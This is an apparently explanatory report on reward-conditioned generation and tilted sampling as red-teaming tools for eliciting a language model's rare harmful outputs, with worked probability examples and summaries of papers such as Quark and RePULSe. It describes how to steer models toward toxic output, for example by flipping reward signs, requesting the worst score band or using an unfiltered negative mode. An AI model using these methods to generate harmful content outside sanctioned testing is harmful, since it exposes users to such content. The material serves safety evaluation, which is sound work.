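# Reward-conditioned generation for finding a model's worst behaviour in red-teaming

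## What is reward-conditioned generation, and why use it in red-teaming?

In reward-conditioned generation, the user specifies a score and a generative model produces the kind of output that would earn it. Researchers developed the method to get good output, such as a simulated robot that walks well or a sentence free of insults. If the score measures harm instead, testers can request a high score to elicit the model's worst behaviour and study it before users encounter it.

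A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution p(y | x) over outputs y. Ordinary use samples one output at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and an offensive one the next, even though the model hasn't changed. The unmodified model's distribution is called its *base distribution*.

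Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, set out to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs, and released 38,961 attacks for others to analyse. Human attackers are slow and expensive, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second model instead. Automated red-teaming with a harm classifier began with this paper. An *attacker model* writes questions, the *target model* answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Of half a million generated questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

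The classifier in that set-up is the *judge*. A person or a language model with grading instructions can also be the judge. The judge gives each output a *harm score*, with higher scores for more harmful output. The scale varies between papers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a judge that grades from 0 to 100, and the researchers count anything above 50 as harmful. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) averages four toxicity ratings that each run from 1 to 5. A 5 is therefore the highest score on one scale and close to the lowest on the other. Any "failure rate" also depends on the threshold the testers choose.

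### The definition and a small example

Write s for the requested score, or *conditioning value*. Reward-conditioned generation means sampling from p(y | x, s), the distribution of outputs given both the prompt and the score. Bayes' rule ties this to the base distribution:

p(y | x, s) = p(s | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(s | x)

If the judge always gives the same output the same score, the first factor is 1 for outputs that score s and 0 for all others. Applying the formula then means discarding every output with a different score and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the matching definition for yes-or-no outcomes, which is the probability that the original policy takes an action given that the run ends in success. This definition still applies when "success" is an outcome nobody wants.

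Suppose a target model's outputs for one prompt get only three different harm scores on a scale from 0 to 10, and the testers count only outputs that score 9 as harmful.

| Harm score | Ordinary sampling | Conditioned on 5 or more | Conditioned on 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 1 |

A tester who draws a thousand ordinary samples still has a 37% chance of never seeing an output that scores 9. Exact conditioning on a score of 9 produces one on the first attempt, though a real model only learns an approximation, which can be poor. Needing fewer samples is the main reason to use the technique. The other is that exact conditioning only produces harmful outputs the target could already generate, since an output with zero probability in the base distribution still has zero probability after conditioning.

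Reward conditioning differs from two more familiar methods, prompt search and reinforcement learning. Prompt search varies the prompt x and leaves the target's distribution unchanged, whereas conditioning can hold the prompt fixed and select among the answers to it. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares prompt search with a ready-made harm classifier to looking for a needle in a haystack, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) distinguishes searches for individual prompts from methods that train a generator of prompts. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise its average score. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker this way, offensive replies rose to over 40%, but the attacker had settled on one approach, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Maximising reward alone does not encourage variety. Exact conditioning preserves it, since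 if two answers both score 9 and one is four times as likely as the other, it remains four times as likely after conditioning. The two methods overlap, however, because reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for straying from a reference distribution, and the optimal policy under that penalty is itself a reweighted version of the reference. *Active Attacks* (2025) goes further and treats red-teaming as sampling diverse prompts according to reward, rather than purely maximising reward.

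### Three quantities that look alike

The last column of the table shows the *elicited failure rate*, the share of outputs that the judge finds harmful when testers condition or steer the model towards harm. Exact conditioning on 9 makes this rate 100% by construction, even if 9 has a base probability of one in a billion, so the rate doesn't show how likely a 9 is without conditioning.

The *deployment failure rate* is the share of outputs that are harmful under the prompts and sampling settings of ordinary use. For the single prompt in the example, it is 0.1% (1.1% with a threshold of 5). For a real service, it is an average over everything users type, most of which testers never see. It also depends on the sampling settings. The Gopher chatbot used a common method called nucleus sampling, drawing each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 80% of the probability.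 Under such a setting, an answer that depends on one unlikely word may never appear in ordinary use, even though the underlying model gives it some probability.

The *worst case* is the most harmful output the target can give to any input in a stated set, however improbable that output is. If the set contains only the example's one prompt, the worst case is the output that scores 9, but adding a second prompt may raise it to 10.

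Published numbers seldom fit just one of these categories. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* steered a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which raised its harmful rate on a set of test prompts from near zero to 19%. The 19% is an elicited rate. The near-zero figure is closer to ordinary behaviour, but it isn't a deployment rate either, because the researchers chose the prompts. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, separate the measures more carefully than most. They report the average toxicity of 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, the tail of that distribution, and the score under adversarial prompts. Test results can also be too low. Perez and colleagues warn that a failure found in only a few generated test cases may be more frequent once the model is in use.

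### Which way the score points

A high reward marks good output in ordinary training but bad output in red-teaming, so a reader who moves between the two can easily get the sign wrong. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model with a reward that ran from 1 for non-toxic text to 0 for toxic text, and sorted the samples into five bands by reward. A tester who wants toxic output from such a model has to request the lowest band. Korbak and colleagues define their reward as minus the probability that a text is toxic, then flip the sign to get what they call a misalignment score.

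In red-teaming, the reward rises with harm. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) computes the attacker's reward as a × (c + d) / 200, where a measures how well the target's response matches the harmful objective, c how harmful its content is and d how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A fully matching response with 8 for harm and 6 for detail earns 0.7. A refusal scores near zero on a, so its reward is also near zero. Flipping the sign of the reward can be enough to turn a method that reduces harm into one that seeks it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) acknowledges that reversing the direction of its optimisation would produce highly toxic text.

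In this report, *harm score* means a number that rises with harm, and *training reward* means the number that a model was trained to increase. The two rank answers in opposite orders only if the training reward measures harm and nothing else. A preference model, which predicts how human raters would judge an answer, also responds to helpfulness and style, so its lowest-scoring answers will include muddled and evasive ones as well as dangerous ones.

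### Conditioning the target or the attacker

The methods so far condition the target's answers, but testers can also condition the attacker's prompts by sampling prompts given that the target's reply scores high. One method from Perez and colleagues comes close to this. It put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r was the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0. This is *tilted sampling*, which makes higher scores more likely without fixing on a particular score. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) explicitly treats writing attack prompts as sampling from a posterior, a distribution updated on evidence, which is the attacker-side counterpart of conditioning the target's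 answers.

Luck is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a model writing an answer. Russo points out that conditioning on success selects both for the actions taken and for lucky draws from the environment, and that a policy which imitates the actions cannot re-create the luck. A language model writing an answer faces no outside randomness, because each token is simply added to the text. But an attacker's environment is the target, whose replies are random. If the example's prompt happens to draw the one-in-a-thousand answer, a record of past attacks will list it with a score of 9, and an attacker trained on that record will treat it as a strong attack even though it fails 999 times in 1,000.

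### From upside-down reinforcement learning to language models

The idea of giving a model the reward as an input, rather than having it predict the reward, comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the agent the desired reward as a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time". The agent learns to follow these commands from its own past, since any stretch of it is an example of how to get the reward it brought. Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million such examples in a single trial of 1,000 steps.

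Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a closely related algorithm at about the same time, in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They pointed out that a mediocre run is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre score, even though it doesn't show how to get a high one. By the same logic, a harmful answer is a perfect demonstration of how to get a high harm score, so it can stay in the training data.

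In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, for reward-conditioned generation. Their model reads the desired return as part of its input sequence, where it acts much like a text prompt. They mention in passing that one can specify "1 for success or 0 for failure". Their benchmarks aimed for high returns, but red-teaming would use the same method to request failure.

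Lu and colleagues applied the idea to text a year later, citing the Decision Transformer as an inspiration. Their model learns to associate each reward band with a marker at the start of the input, and at test time they request the best band. In 25 tries per prompt, the original GPT-2 model produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 3.5% for the conditioned model. Korbak and colleagues then used the technique in pretraining, with one marker for good text and one for bad, and average toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. In both papers the model learns both ends of the scale, and the researchers then sample from the good end, whereas red-teaming would start from the bad end.

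### How far red-teaming already uses it

No established red-teaming method is called reward-conditioned generation. Some related methods are closer to it than others, and the main question about each is what exactly it conditions on.

The closest work on language models is probably *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025). It trains one model in positive, negative and refusing modes, and a random string in the hidden system prompt selects between them. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), which credits the method to Si and colleagues, describes the negative mode as unfiltered and meant for red-teaming. But the string selects only a mode, not a degree, so a tester cannot ask for a 9 rather than a 5. The training data also included a specially generated negative response to every prompt, so the negative mode reflects those examples at least as much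 as anything the model would have produced unaided. *Reverse Constitutional AI* is less similar because it trains a model towards toxicity and gives the tester no score to request.

Driving simulators offer a closer match. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) controls simulated road users through three reward components, for collisions with vehicles, collisions with the road edge and reaching the goal, and users can tilt each one up or down. Tilting the vehicle-collision component up makes a car at a left turn keep further to the right and avoid a crash, while negative tilting generates collision scenarios for testing. *CAT* (2023) conditions on an event rather than a score. It looks for the most probable movements of surrounding vehicles, given that one collides with the car under test. This gives the most likely crash for each traffic situation, whereas sampling would give the whole range of crashes.

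## How is a model trained to produce output at a requested score?

The training doesn't need a new loss function. A language model already predicts each token from the text before it, so if that text includes a score, ordinary training teaches the model what answers with that score look like. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers from the target model on a large set of prompts.
2. Have the judge give each answer a harm score.
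3. Attach the score to the example, in front of the answer.
4. Train a copy of the model to predict the answer's tokens from the prompt and the score.
5. To generate, put the conditioning value where the score was and sample an answer.

Step 3 uses the score the answer earned, even if the model had been asked for a different score. In Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, the agent acts on a target value, and the algorithm then relabels the run with the value it achieved. Likewise, if a model was asked for a 9 and its answer scored 2, the answer becomes a correct example of a 2.

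A tester could also discard the harmless answers and train only on the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues tried the equivalent for high scores, training a model to imitate only the top 10% of their data. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, this did about as well as the Decision Transformer (an average of 56.7 against 56.1). On Atari games, where there was much less data, it did far worse. It scored 28.5 on Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Red-teaming probably resembles the Atari case more, because severe failures are usually scarce and the model can still learn how to write from the harmless answers.

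### What the training converges to

Sampling answers to a prompt x and scoring them produces each pair of answer y and score s with probability p(y | x) × p(s | x, y). Among the pairs with a given score, each answer therefore appears in proportion to this product, which is Bayes' rule from the previous section without the constant p(s | x):

p(y | x, s) ∝ p(s | x, y) × p(y | x)

The next-token loss on one example is

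loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, s, y₍<ₜ₎)

where q is the model's prediction and y₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the average loss is lowest when q equals the true conditional distribution. So nobody has to calculate p(s | x), because training on labelled samples applies Bayes' rule implicitly.

In the earlier example, answers that score 9 have a combined base probability of one in a thousand. Suppose one of them has a base probability of one in a million. Conditioning on 9 multiplies its probability by a thousand, to one in a thousand. The probability of every other answer that scores 9 rises by the same factor, so an unusual kind of failure remains unusual among the failures, and a tester still needs many samples to see it.

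The training data will probably also lack the one-in-a-million answer, since even 100,000 samples for that prompt would have a 90% chance of not containing it. Bayes' rule still gives the answer a definite probability, but the trained model has to estimate it from other examples. Requests for scores above the highest in the data depend entirely on this kind of extrapolation.

The model may also learn to ignore the score. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Steerable by Design* that a conditioning signal can lower the best achievable loss by at most the information it adds to the preceding text. A rare failure adds very little. In the example, a label for whether an answer scores 9 carries about 0.011 bits on average, while text with a perplexity of 11 (a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict) carries about 3.5 bits per token. A model that ignored the label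 could therefore reach almost the same loss as one that used it.

One remedy is to show the model harmful examples more often during training. If the extra weight depends only on the score, it changes how common each score is but not which answers go with it, so p(y | x, s) stays the same. Kumar and colleagues derive an optimal policy that similarly keeps the distribution of runs for each score and weights the scores in proportion to e^(Z/β), where Z is the score and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. They also multiply the signals in the network's intermediate layers by an embedding of the score (a vector that represents it), which prevents the network from ignoring the score.

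### Ways to encode the score

The simplest encoding is a pair of tokens, one for good text and one for bad. Korbak and colleagues put one of these before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its reward reached a threshold. This worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. They left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. Their training data were web documents and code rather than a model's own samples, so p(y | x) in the formula describes that data. If asked for bad text, such a model would imitate bad web text, which may differ from the failures of a finished chatbot.

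Adding the tokens to an existing model is harder. Korbak and colleagues set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the existing ones plus a little noise, but alignment and capabilities still dropped notably over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. A tester who stopped fine-tuning too early might mistake this damage for the target's own failures.

Two tokens can't distinguish an answer just past the threshold from a much worse one. Quark, Lu and colleagues' method, divides answers into several bands of equal number and gives each band its own token. More bands allow finer requests, but equal bands work poorly when failures are rare. In the running example, only 1.1% of answers score above 0, so the worst fifth is mostly harmless answers. The table shows the best each encoding could achieve if all samples came from the example's one prompt and the model learned the conditional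 distribution perfectly.

| Encoding | Request | Share of answers that score 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Ordinary sampling | 0.1% |
| Five equal bands | Worst band | 0.5% |
| Good and bad tokens, threshold at 5 | Bad | 9.1% |
| Exact score | 9 | 100% |

With five bands, requesting a band can make an answer at most five times as likely in this one-prompt case. When the bands cover many prompts, the increase can be larger for a mild prompt, because fewer of its answers fall in the worst band. For rare harms, a tester would do better to set the bands at fixed scores and make the worst one narrow.

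The Decision Transformer takes the requested return as a number, so the user can enter any value. A learned linear layer converts the number into a vector of the same size as the model's other inputs. Chen and colleagues varied the request over a wide range and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. In Pong and two of the simulated robot tasks, the two returns matched almost perfectly. During a run, the program subtracts each reward from the request, so the model's input is always the return still to be achieved. For text, a judge usually scores an answer only once it is complete, so the request would stay fixed.

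A model can also be conditioned on information other than a score. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists successors to the Decision Transformer that condition on future states, other statistics of a run, or example trajectories.

### Requesting several attributes at once

SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) conditions a model on several scores at once. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a 13-billion-parameter model learns to predict attribute scores from 0 to 4 and then labels an existing set of conversations. A 70-billion-parameter model trains on the labelled answers. The dataset in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these attributes measures harm, so a tester would have to add a harm score. The tester could then request high harm and high coherence together, which should exclude garbled text that the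 judge happens to score as harmful.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) points out that SteerLM's answers come from existing datasets rather than from the model being trained. The base distribution in Bayes' rule is then that of whoever wrote those answers. In the paper's re-implementation, SteerLM moved far from its starting model and its perplexity became very high. This is weak evidence about SteerLM itself because the re-implementation differed from the original, but a red-team tester should sample answers from the target model in any case.

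The original training also doesn't ensure that the model's answers have the requested attributes. Wang and colleagues address this in SteerLM 2.0, which explicitly uses Bayes' rule to combine a scorer's estimate of p(attributes | x, y) with a model of ordinary answers. It then trains the conditioned model towards the resulting distribution.

Some combinations of attributes are rare in training data. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so there are few examples of answers that are very helpful and badly wrong. Rewards-in-Context, a related method, converts a user's preferences into one combination of scores and requests that combination. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) tested this kind of request on generated molecules. For 4 of the 24 goals, directly requesting the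 ideal combination did worse than the paper's alternatives, because the combination paired a high value of one property with a low value of another, and the two usually rise together. A request for harmful but polite text could fail for the same reason if nearly all the harmful examples were rude.

### Quark's loop and the toxic end of the scale

Quark repeats the procedure instead of training once. Lu and colleagues sampled continuations from GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, and sorted them by score into five equal bands. They then trained the model on all the bands equally. After some training, they had the model generate new text with the best band's token, added this text to the pool, re-sorted the pool, and began the cycle again.

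The training objective for band k, whose token is rₖ, is to maximise the average of

log p(y | x, rₖ) − β Σₜ KLₜ

KLₜ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction for token t has moved from the original GPT-2's. Its weight β was 0.05. This penalty keeps the text fluent, but it also pulls every band towards ordinary output, so the model doesn't learn the exact conditional distribution.

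On 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations each and recorded the most toxic one.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark, best band | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

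On creative-writing prompts from outside the training data, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 61% to 1.8%. Human raters also found Quark's text less toxic overall, but the difference was smaller. They judged it less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. These results are from a small model in 2022, so they show that the method can work, but a current chatbot might not produce similar numbers.

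Training on every band was important for quality. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best band, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspected that the model had overfitted. A model trained only on toxic text would probably become repetitive in the same way.

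Lu and colleagues compared the bands and found that toxicity rose steadily from the best to the worst at every stage of training, so the model also responds to requests for toxic output. They suggest erasing the tokens for highly toxic bands before releasing a model, so that users can't request them. But they didn't use the worst band to search for failures, so any claim about what such a search would find is an inference.

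Their results also suggest a difficulty for that search, because toxicity fell in every band during training, including the worst. This is probably because each round added text generated with the best band's token, which made the whole pool milder. The "worst fifth" of that pool may therefore be mild too. A tester who wanted to study the original GPT-2 would do better to train only on the first pool of samples. The tester could also generate new text with the worst band's token, which would probably make the output more toxic over successive rounds. The choice of token matters. When Lu and colleagues generated new text with randomly chosen tokens, 10.9% of prompts still had a toxic continuation after training, compared with 3.5% when they used the best band's token.

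### Amplifying the request with classifier-free guidance

A trained model may follow the request only weakly. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it at generation time by comparing two predictions from the same model, one with the score and one without. Let c be the prompt plus the answer so far, and t a candidate for the next token. The guided prediction g is

log g(t) = log p(t | c) + γ × [log p(t | c, s) − log p(t | c)] + constant

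Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary sampling, and γ = 1 gives sampling conditioned on the score. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. The model has to predict text both with and without a score, so its training must include some examples that have no score.

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals log p(s | c, t) − log p(s | c), which measures how much choosing t raises the chance that the finished answer scores s. The guided distribution is therefore proportional to p(t | c) × p(s | c, t)^γ.

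Suppose the model must choose between two tokens. The first has a probability of 99% and leads to an answer that scores 9 in 0.1% of cases. The second has a probability of 1% and leads to such an answer in 10% of cases. Conditioning on a score of 9 raises the second token's probability to about 50%, and guidance with γ = 2 raises it to 99%. Guidance is therefore useful for finding failures, but the guided samples no longer follow p(y | x, s). Exact conditioning keeps the relative frequencies of different failures, while guidance with γ above 1 generally distorts them, so guided samples aren't a reliable way to judge which kind of failure is more common.

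Peysakhovich and Berman extend guidance to goals that the user chooses after training. Their model conditions on a list of properties v instead of a single score. At each token, the program compares the conditioned and unconditioned predictions for a sample of such lists and averages the differences:

log g(t) = log p(t | c) + γ × averageᵥ { r̂(v) × [log p(t | c, v) − log p(t | c)] } + constant

Here r̂(v) is the user's reward for the list v, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output moves towards lists with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards. Changing the goal requires only a new reward function, but each list in the sample adds another run of the model for every token.

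A model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on molecules written as text, with 25 measured properties. When asked directly for particular properties, it satisfied more than 95% of them on average in a single attempt. Reward-weighted guidance increased reward about as much as many steps of reinforcement learning, without losing variety. When the best combination of properties was already known, requesting it directly still worked better on average.

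For red-teaming, this would let testers measure several aspects of harm once and decide later how to weigh them. That study did not test the method on harmful text, and two of its design choices would make rare failures harder to find. The program allows only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the unconditioned prediction, which would remove the dangerous token in the two-token example. The formula also underestimates tokens whose outcomes vary widely, as Peysakhovich and Berman note. These include tokens that usually lead to harmless text but occasionally to a severe failure.

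### A control channel separate from the prompt

When the score is part of the text, other text can compete with it. Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a simple mixture. If f is some feature of the coming text, such as its style, then a model that must infer f from the context c predicts the next token t as

p(t | c) = Σ_f p(t | c, f) × p(f | c)

Whoever writes the context can change p(f | c). For example, a few sentences in the style of an internet forum can make the model more likely to produce forum text. If the user instead supplies f as a separate input, the model predicts from p(t | c, f) directly and doesn't need to infer f from c. A score token in the prompt also supplies f, but it is part of the same input sequence as the rest of the text, where a user could add a contradictory score.

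Castillo and colleagues built a model with a separate input for control. They describe the upcoming text using 844 groups of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. During pretraining, an encoder receives a list of features that are present or absent in the next segment. The part of the model that generates the text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. To make the control signal more informative, the researchers also spliced documents together so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next.

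A test measured how well the resulting 3-billion-parameter model kept to a requested concept when an attacker added text designed to remove the concept. A language model scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2.

| Method | Share of concept score left after a search for attack prompts |
|---|---|
| Separate channel, signal built from examples | 92% |
| Separate channel, signal built from a one-sentence description | 88% |
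| SteerLM-style list in the prompt, on a Pythia model | 73% |
| Plain instruction in the prompt, on Qwen2.5 | 26% |
| Plain instruction in the prompt, on SmolLM3 | 19% |

Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed only 2 of 37 concepts from the model with the separate channel when the signal came from examples. It removed 11 of 33 from the SteerLM-style model.

The models in the table differ in more than their control channel, so a smaller experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Castillo and colleagues trained a model with 412 million parameters and a conventional one with 399 million on the same data and recipe. After the attacks, the 412-million-parameter model's concept scores stayed between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the conventional model reached at most 0.83.

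This method conditions on features, so it has no harm score to raise. A tester could build a control signal from the difference between harmful and harmless examples, as the researchers did for their concepts, but the researchers didn't test this for harm. If this worked, the model would follow the request even on prompts whose wording pushes it towards safe answers, so the tester could compare the same request across many prompts.

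The protection covers only the text input. Attacks that wrote directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the control. In ordinary use the model also predicts its own features for the next segment, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate those predictions through the text. The channel must also be present from the start of pretraining, so testers can't add it to an existing target. Labelling enough data for a single pass without repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining itself.

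## Can harmful output be sampled without training the model on scores?

Yes, at least approximately. Testers can leave the target model's weights alone and use the judge's harm scores to decide which of its outputs to favour. Tilted sampling does this by drawing outputs from the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the harm score and β sets the strength of the tilt. Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) over every possible output, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary sampling, and a larger β shifts probability towards the highest scores.

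In the running example, setting β = 1 multiplies the weight of a score of 5 by e^5 (about 148) and the weight of a score of 9 by e^9 (about 8,100). After dividing by Z = 10.6 to normalize, the probability of a score of 9 is 0.77, up from 0.001.

| Harm score | Ordinary sampling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Conditioned on 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.094 | 0.00002 | 0 |
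| 5 | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.003 | 0.909 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.766 | 0.997 | 0.091 |

With a cut-off at 5, outputs that score 5 are still ten times as common as outputs that score 9. The tilt with β = 1 makes 9s more than five times as common as 5s, but lets through some harmless outputs. The tilt needs no cut-off, which helps a tester who doesn't know how high the target's scores go, but the tester has to fit β to the judge's scale. If the same judge scored out of 100 instead of 10, β = 0.1 would give the same distribution.

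As with exact conditioning, outputs with the same score keep their relative frequencies. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) note in *Steered Not Stirred* that an output the target cannot produce also stays impossible.

The exponential form also has a justification. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give the standard result that this distribution maximises

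average reward − λ × KL(q ‖ p), with λ = 1/β

where the second term penalises distance from the base distribution. In the example with β = 1, the average harm score is 7.6 and the divergence is 5.2, which leaves 2.4. Exact conditioning on a 9 earns the full 9 but has a divergence of 6.9, which leaves 2.1. Ordinary sampling has no divergence and earns only 0.06. For a given departure from the target's normal behaviour, then, no other distribution has a higher average harm score.

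### Why exact tilting is too slow for long text

A tester who could score every possible output could calculate q directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) did a calculation of this kind in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, adding up the exact probability of all bad outputs for one prompt. This was feasible only because they limited the output to two tokens, and it still took about 50,000 evaluations of a small model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens.

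Rejection sampling doesn't require the full list. The tester draws ordinary outputs and keeps each one with probability e^(β(r − 9)), where 9 is the highest possible score in the example. With β = 1, this keeps every 9, about 2% of the 5s and about one in 8,000 of the 0s. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly, but getting each one takes an average of 766 ordinary samples. Getting a 9 by chance takes 1,000, so the reduction is small.

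A real saving requires tilting each token as the target writes it:

q(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) × V(x, y₍≤ₜ₎)

V is the average of e^(β r) over all the ways the target might finish the text. In the previous section's two-token example, the first token (99% probable) leads to a score of 9 in 0.1% of cases, and the second (1% probable) does so in 10%. If all other answers score 0 and β = 1, V is about 9 for the first token and 811 for the second. Tilting therefore raises the second token's probability from 1% to 47%. But calculating V exactly requires looking at every continuation, which is the original problem.

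Steering vectors don't sample from the tilted distribution either, even when the steered model's output has high harm scores. Entesari and colleagues add a separate vector to the model's last hidden state at each position in the answer, and point out that such vectors generally can't produce the tilted distribution. The right adjustment depends on what the model has written so far, but their vector for the tenth token is the same whatever the first nine were.

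### Best-of-N

The simplest approximation is to draw N ordinary outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In the running example, the best of 100 outputs scores 9 about 9.5% of the time, 5 about 57% of the time and 0 the remaining 33%. Getting a 9 as often as the tilt does, 77% of the time, would take about 1,450 outputs.

Best-of-N can make any given output at most N times as likely, however harmful it is, while the β = 1 tilt makes an output scored 9 about 766 times as likely. But best-of-N doesn't need the target's token probabilities, so it works on a model that testers can reach only through a chat window. Everything it finds also comes from sampling the target normally. If the tester records how many samples it took to find an output, that count is direct evidence of how rare the output is, which the cleverer methods below usually lose.

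### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-N spends as much computation on hopeless outputs as on promising ones, because it scores them only at the end. Sequential Monte Carlo checks them along the way. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe the procedure for reasoning problems, but the same formulas cover a harm score:

1. The target begins N texts, adding one token or one sentence to each.
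2. A look-ahead function V̂, which approximates V, values each partial text. The weight of a text is its new value divided by its value one step earlier.
3. The program draws N texts from this pool with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so it copies promising texts and drops others.
4. The target extends the surviving texts, and the process repeats until they are complete. For a complete text, V̂ equals e^(β r).

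Suppose a tester runs this method with 100 texts on the two-token example. On average, one text starts with the second token. With a perfect look-ahead function, about 47 start with it after the first round of resampling. Finishing the 100 texts then gives an average of 4.8 answers that score 9, compared with 0.2 from 100 ordinary samples. The method can still fail at the first step, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 texts starts with the second token, which leaves resampling with no such text to copy.

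Zhu and Lu prove that without guidance during generation, the computation needed to sample from the tilted distribution can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. With a look-ahead function whose Bellman error is at most on the order of 1/T, it grows only polynomially, so longer texts need more accurate functions. The Bellman error is the mismatch between a partial text's value and the average value one step later.

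This result is less encouraging for rare failures because the bound on computation can be very large. For the simplest version of the algorithm, the bound is proportional to L⁶T²/δ, where δ is the permitted error and L is the largest factor by which the look-ahead value can change in one step. In the two-token example, choosing the second token raises the value from 17 to 811, a factor of 47, and 47⁶ is about 10 billion. The algorithm may need far less computation than this upper bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a tester can find a rare failure quickly.

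Zhu and Lu list several ways to learn the look-ahead function. One trains a classifier to distinguish between ordinary partial texts and those from the tilted distribution, and another predicts the finished text's reward from its beginning. Both need examples of the failures the tester is looking for. If the training samples contain no severe failure, the function has no basis for assigning high values to the openings that lead to one.

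### A learned proposal: RePULSe

Testers can also train a second language model, called a *proposal*, to write the outputs that the tilt favours. The proposal is trained on scores and learns to be harmful, but it is separate from the target.

Zhao and colleagues use a proposal in RePULSe, a training method whose aim is to make bad outputs rarer. Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers an output's probability only when the model happens to sample it. As the model improves, it samples its remaining failures less often, so they get less and less correction. RePULSe uses the proposal to keep finding them. Its reward is a training reward, which is high for good output, so the tilt has a minus sign:

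σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(−β r(x, y))

In each training step, the proposal generates several outputs for a prompt and a reward model scores them. The program weights each output to correct for the difference between the proposal and σ, then updates the proposal to match σ more closely. The target also generates outputs, and a combined update raises its average reward and lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the proposal found. Because σ includes the target's current distribution p, the search adjusts as the target changes.

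Zhao and colleagues wanted the proposal q to cover many kinds of failure, so they trained it to minimise KL(σ ‖ q), which is large when q misses something that σ makes likely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises a proposal less for finding one kind of failure and repeating it. Perez and colleagues' attacker, which often used the word "invisible", illustrates this kind of repetition.

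They also briefly tried a threshold instead of the exponential, and it did worse. They suspect this is because the proposal learns nothing from a batch in which no output crosses the threshold, whereas the exponential always pushes it towards the worst output available. This is a practical reason to use tilting when failures are rare, but the testing was limited.

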